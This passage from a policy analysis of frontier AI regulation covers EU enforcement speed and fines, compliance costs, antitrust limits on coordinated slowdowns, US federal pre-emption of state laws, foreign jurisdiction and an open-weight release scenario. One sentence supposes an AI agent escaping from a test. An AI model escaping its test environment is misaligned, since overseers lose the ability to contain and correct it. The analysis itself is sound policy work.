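- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

A company can contest the presumption, as it can under the AI Act. Apple persuaded the Commission not to designate iMessage, while ByteDance, TikTok's owner, challenged its designation in court and lost. Outsiders can estimate user numbers and turnover more easily than training compute, so the AI Office may have more trouble establishing the basic facts.

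The first results give some idea of how long enforcement takes:

| Case | Opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite (DSA) | April 2024 | Binding promise to withdraw a rewards scheme, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| Apple (DMA) | March 2024 | €500 million fine, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Meta (DMA) | March 2024 | €200 million fine, April 2025 | 13 months |
| X (DSA) | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Almost 24 months |

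Christoph notes that the Commission opened its case against X within months of the DSA's main duties taking effect, then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but imposed no fines in the first year. He thinks the early cases still made platforms take the law more seriously, which is plausible, though he gives no measure of how their behaviour changed. The Commission had a larger and more experienced team for those cases than it has for AI.

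If the Commission opens an investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic this month and works at the speed of the DMA and X cases, it will decide between January and December 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about 40 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2027 alone, so the decision would concern models that few people still used. The Commission might get faster results by threatening to suspend a product. When it threatened to suspend the TikTok Lite rewards scheme, TikTok stopped the scheme within days and later promised not to bring it back. But the scheme was new and not very important to TikTok, and a developer will fight much harder for its main model.

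The fines were also far below the legal limits. The DMA allows up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches, and Apple and Meta each paid about 0.15%. The same share of a $40 billion turnover would be $60 million. A fine of that size would offset the $30 million gained by skipping safety tests in the earlier example only if the company had at least a 50% chance of paying it. These were the first decisions under a new law, and the Commission may become stricter, but the fines are still a better guide to what a developer can expect than the maximum in the AI Act.

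### Whether the laws protect large companies

Some compliance costs hardly vary with a company's size, so regulation can protect established companies even if it doesn't mention them. Suppose that writing a framework, testing models and preparing reports costs $5 million a year. That is 0.0125% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $40 billion, but 0.83% for one with $600 million, a share 67 times as large.

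The state laws limit the effect by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most duties. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to protect small companies that are not at the frontier. At the assumed cost, no company with the full duties would pay more than 1% of its revenue. The EU has no revenue test for its top tier, so a start-up with revenue of €50 million and a model above 10^25 FLOP might spend a tenth of its revenue.

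Even that is small compared with the cost of competing at all. OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 is 10,000 times the assumed annual compliance bill. Disclosure laws are therefore unlikely to keep new rivals out. Heavier rules could matter more. Amodei's latest proposals for legislation include audits, embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves itself, and a company with 50 staff would find it hard to host a permanent team of evaluators. Legislators could pay for the team with a levy on the largest companies, or require a small company to host a team only when its model shows a dangerous ability.

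Officials disagree about how competitive the market is. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, said in March 2026 that concentration did not seem to be a problem because the country had at least five frontier laboratories, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Having five rivals that keep overtaking one another is good for customers but less clearly good for safety, since each has a reason to cut testing short. The EU's competition chief is more optimistic and says competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That is probably true of faults that customers notice, since they can switch to another supplier, but not of harm to people who aren't customers.

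### When competitors may agree to slow down

If the race is dangerous, the obvious remedy is for the leading companies to slow down together. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But an agreement among competitors to produce less is a classic breach of competition law.

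Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains the American rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds outright, without considering the reasons for them, and agreements to limit output are one of these. The risk therefore depends on how companies design a pause:

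| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies agree with one another to pause | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output |
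| A statute orders all of them to pause | Very low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

To make a pause effective, companies would want a clear trigger, a way to check on one another and a penalty for cheating. All of these are evidence of an agreement, so they also make the pause easier to attack in court.

Safety may not be an accepted defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. Few company lawyers would want to rely on that, since a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

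Amodei wrote in a September essay that some safety talks between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the following day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, within days of the essay, four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceXAI, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. In their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and Altman's reply an acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

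The consumers have no internal documents, and public essays that agree with each other do not prove a joint commitment. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence, but the companies may only have exchanged safety techniques. The consumers also have to show harm. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that slower progress could hurt paying subscribers. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before weakens that claim, although the consumers could reply that progress would otherwise have been even faster. Whatever its merits, the suit gives companies a reason to say less in public about how they cooperate.

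The Trump administration was unsympathetic to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the two together would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but in October the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of large companies agreed, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

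Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but whether it is right depends on what the companies would agree to. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller rivals could catch up, so the agreement would weaken the leaders' position rather than protect it. The leaders would benefit if the limit also stopped anyone else from reaching their level, or if they saved money on training while charging the same prices. An exemption could rule out both by covering only safety measures and forbidding any discussion of prices or customers.

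Much useful cooperation needs no antitrust exemption. Three companies could probably tell one another how an agent escaped from a test and how they fixed the flaw. They would take a much greater legal risk by promising that none would release a new model until all had fixed it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Legal uncertainty still discourages companies from doing that work. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers often cannot approve even technical discussions about security, and that legal review may be a greater obstacle for small start-ups.

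Official guidance could remove some of this uncertainty. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on collaboration between competitors, as the Mercatus Center notes. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of competition experts opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not publish a count of the answers, but most of the panel was not asking for special treatment for the Chamber's members. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favorable answer would make sharing information safer, but a joint pause would still be risky because the answer would not bind state attorneys general or consumers like those in *Buist*.

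Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. A similar exemption would cover warnings about escaped agents and stolen weights, but probably not a promise to stop training. For a pause in training, Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires every frontier developer to stop when its models reach a specified capability level. The companies would not need an agreement among themselves, and a government would decide when they could resume.

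## Deciding which government can bind the developer

A statutory pause, like any other duty, binds a company only if the government behind it has authority over that company. OpenAI works in California, answers to federal law and sells in Europe, so three governments can claim authority over it at once, each on a different basis:

| Government | Source of its authority | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
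| A US state | The company works or does business there | A court strikes the law down, or Congress displaces it |
| The US federal government | Congress can regulate trade between states and with other countries, and its laws override state laws | Congress passes nothing, and the president cannot displace state law alone |
| A foreign market, such as the EU | The company offers its model there | The company stays away, or owns nothing there that officials can seize |

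### The constitutional case against state laws

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, use it to argue that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave regulation of model development to Congress. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups and helped fund the campaign against a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

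Few AI laws openly favour local companies, which would be the clearest violation, so the argument depends on two other rules. Under the *Pike* test, a court strikes down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The second rule restricts a state's control of conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders.

The main obstacle for a16z is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. The Court reasoned that farmers could change all their farms, set some aside for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI developers lack these options. A developer cannot easily keep a model out of one state, and it cannot write a safety framework for New York alone because the framework describes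 the whole company. Many customers use AI for free, so there may be no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that paperwork makes anyone safer, since a malicious developer could complete all of it and still release a harmful product.

They published this in September 2025, mainly to criticize a California bill on automated decisions, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and the original RAISE Act. Much of the argument concerns small companies, which the final frontier laws exempt from most duties. Their worry that New York could stop a developer in Washington State from releasing a model also no longer applies, because lawmakers removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

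The costs also look modest beside those in *Ross*, where four justices would have let the pork producers' case continue, partly because the law could add $290 million to $348 million in costs. If ten AI developers each spent the $5 million a year assumed earlier, the total would be $50 million, about a sixth of the lower figure. The $5 million is only an illustration, but the true cost would have to be several times higher to match a burden the Court accepted.

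The states' defence is weakest on the benefits of their laws. Nobody has yet shown that publishing a safety framework prevents accidents, and a judge who demanded evidence would find little. States can answer that they need not wait for a disaster to regulate a danger to their residents, and courts usually give legislators some latitude on safety. California can also answer that it is largely regulating conduct within its own borders, since several of the leading developers have their headquarters there, but Illinois would find that argument harder to make.

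The December 2025 executive order objects to "50 discordant" sets of rules. Counts of AI legislation differ. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in 2025 alone, while UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counted 1,116 relevant bills over the six years to 2025, of which 175 became law. The UC Davis team had excluded nearly 400 bills from a standard database because they had nothing to do with AI. Only three of the enacted laws regulate frontier developers in the way SB 53 does, and those three share most of their text. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's rapid alignment with California an example of the "Sacramento Effect". The order's objection is therefore much stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier laws, although the three frontier laws still differ on incident deadlines and audits.

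A free-speech challenge may be a greater threat to these laws than the Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy cite rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that mandatory disclosures burdened social media companies' speech. Much of what SB 53 makes developers disclose is factual, such as which tests they ran, but an estimate of catastrophic risk is partly opinion. The same court is now considering xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the trial judge refused to block that law while the case continued. The appeal could give the first good indication of how SB 53 would fare against a free-speech challenge.

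### Attempts to displace the state laws

Congress could end the constitutional argument by passing a statute that pre-empts state law. Republicans first tried in 2025, with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language in November. That attempt also failed.

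President Trump then acted without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of 11 December 2025, uses several forms of pressure:

- The attorney general must create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some leftover federal broadband money.
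- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

The order directs federal officials and does not block states from enforcing their laws, although UC Davis says it does. A state law stays in force until a court, Congress or an agency with power from Congress displaces it. The disclosure standard would matter most to frontier developers because it covers the same subjects as SB 53, but the communications regulator would first have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models.

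State Senator Scott Wiener expected the task force to target SB 53, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*, and 20 California lawmakers threatened to sue over the order. The Justice Department instead concentrated on Colorado. In April 2026 xAI challenged that state's discrimination law on six constitutional grounds, including the Commerce Clause, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department joined the case two weeks later but based its argument on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any ruling. In August the department also backed xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight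 against nudify ban* (2026) reported.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and a company would look odd challenging a law it had publicly supported. A suit becomes more likely once a state tries to fine someone.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a federal law. CSIS describes them as a lean document that would pre-empt existing and future state AI laws in favour of a light national framework. Governor Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act a week later. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. Colorado had already repealed that law, as Sequeira pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The Electronic Privacy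 Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. A court would consider a policy statement but decide for itself whether a state law is pre-empted.

### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that combined pre-emption of state laws with federal duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have required transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

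Their FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, is narrower in subject but has stronger duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, with spending measured over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Test | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report at release; incident reports |
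| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly audit; registration |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a verifier that the government licenses |

The spending test covers some of the well-funded laboratories that the states' $500 million revenue threshold leaves out. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary finding would allow a suspension of 45 days, and a full finding would allow renewable suspensions of 90 days. The secretary would have to give reasons, and the company could appeal. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, so a repeat of June's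 export order would need a different justification.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the ban would apparently reach laws already in force despite the word "new". General laws would still apply, so California could probably still bring a case like the one against OpenAI. State whistleblower protections may also survive, since they are not among the three subjects.

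The bill would regulate the developers it covers more strictly than any state now does, and state attorneys general could choose to help enforce it. But it would limit how officials could update the federal rule when it becomes outdated. They could raise the compute threshold but, according to the summary, not lower it, which they would need to do to cover some leading models that now fall below it. If courts read the pre-emption clause broadly, states could not fill that gap either.

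Trahan has since changed position. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a new outline of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. This would let a state cover smaller models, but somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report any theft of model weights within ten days, while a state law requires a report within 72 hours, but only if someone is hurt. The state's deadline is shorter, but the federal law covers more thefts. US health privacy law handles a similar problem by comparing individual provisions instead of whole statutes, and by defining what makes a state's provision "more stringent". The same method would work here, but companies would still have to follow several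 sets of rules.

No federal statute had displaced a state frontier law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still in committee in September, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). States are also pressing for a federal law. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general called on Congress for a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

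President Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this as a reason for Democrats to settle for light rules. The threat of a veto could equally result in no federal law, leaving the state laws in place. A compromise seems possible if the president wants pre-emption badly enough to accept stronger federal duties in return.

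### How the EU reaches a foreign company

Anyone who supplies a model in the EU has to meet the EU AI Act's rules, even if the model was developed in California, much as a supplier of imported toys has to meet EU toy rules. The Act's term is "placing on the market", which means supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Selling access over the internet counts, as does offering a free download. A volunteer group with no commercial activity might fall outside the definition.

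A provider from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative there. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the AI Office, and must end the arrangement if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. Providers of open-source models do not need a representative unless their models pose systemic risk.

A company that withholds its model from the EU loses its European sales but generally avoids these duties. The model can still endanger Europeans. A criminal in another country could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, and the AI Office would have no right to the developer's test results. The dispute over models still in testing raises the same problem at an earlier stage.

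Other companies may supply the EU market but own nothing in it. Member states' courts can enforce a Commission fine against property in the EU, but American courts have traditionally declined to collect penalties for foreign governments. European regulators have struggled, for example, to collect privacy fines from Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU. France, Greece and Italy each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintained that EU law did not apply to it.

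This is a smaller problem with the leading American developers, which have European subsidiaries, staff and customers. Against a company without them, the Commission's best option is probably to act through intermediaries, such as app stores, cloud providers and European firms that build products on the model. These businesses have property in the EU and a reason to obey.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

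South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Its special safety duties cover advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government set that threshold by decree, so it can change it without a new statute. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a system for managing safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. OpenAI earns that much in roughly 16 seconds. The government has also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. The Act will therefore influence foreign developers mostly because they want to stay on good terms with the ministry.

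China has no comparable compute threshold. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public there. A service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, which in practice works much like approval before release. Political content is a major focus of the rules. The internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked for breaking them, so China can enforce the rules without collecting a fine from abroad. But a Chinese company that only publishes model weights for foreigners to download may have few obligations under these measures.

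The United Kingdom relies on developers' cooperation. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Without such a law, the AI Security Institute needs the companies' consent to test their models.

### An open-weight model released abroad

Suppose a company with no staff or property in the EU or the United States trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights for free. People download it 300,000 times in ten days. Researchers then discover that the model can write working attacks on common hospital software.

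The EU's AI Act treats the company as a provider and presumes that its model poses systemic risk, so the usual concessions for open-source models do not apply. The AI Office can demand documents and order the company to withdraw the model. The company might ignore both, but a repository with European offices would probably take the files down. Removing them would keep casual users from finding the model but would not affect the 300,000 existing copies. Anyone who has a copy can upload it elsewhere or strip out its safeguards, usually without becoming a provider.

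California, New York, Illinois and South Korea would not apply their frontier duties, because the model is below 10^26 operations. Training it with five times as much compute would put it above all four thresholds, but to enforce these duties, which mostly concern reports, a state would have to sue a company that might never appear in court. A licence or export control in the United States could not withhold a model that someone else had already published.

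In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model's weights. Removing the app helped because the authority was concerned about personal data, which DeepSeek's own service collected. It would have achieved very little if the concern had been what people could do with the model on their own computers.

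Advocates of light regulation conclude that strict domestic rules handicap local companies while foreign models spread freely. This is a serious objection to a licence that delays every release by months, but a much weaker one to disclosure, which costs a leading developer a tiny share of its budget. Disclosure can also help with foreign models, because open-weight models lag about half a year behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If a domestic developer reports in January that its newest model can break into hospital software, hospitals have until about July to fix the software before an open-weight model can do the same. But they can use that time only if the regulator passes on the warning, which none of the three state laws requires an agency to do.

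The developer's own government is best placed to stop the release itself, which has to happen before the weights are public. Other governments can offer that government something in return, such as access to advanced chips, or agree with it that each will restrain its own companies.
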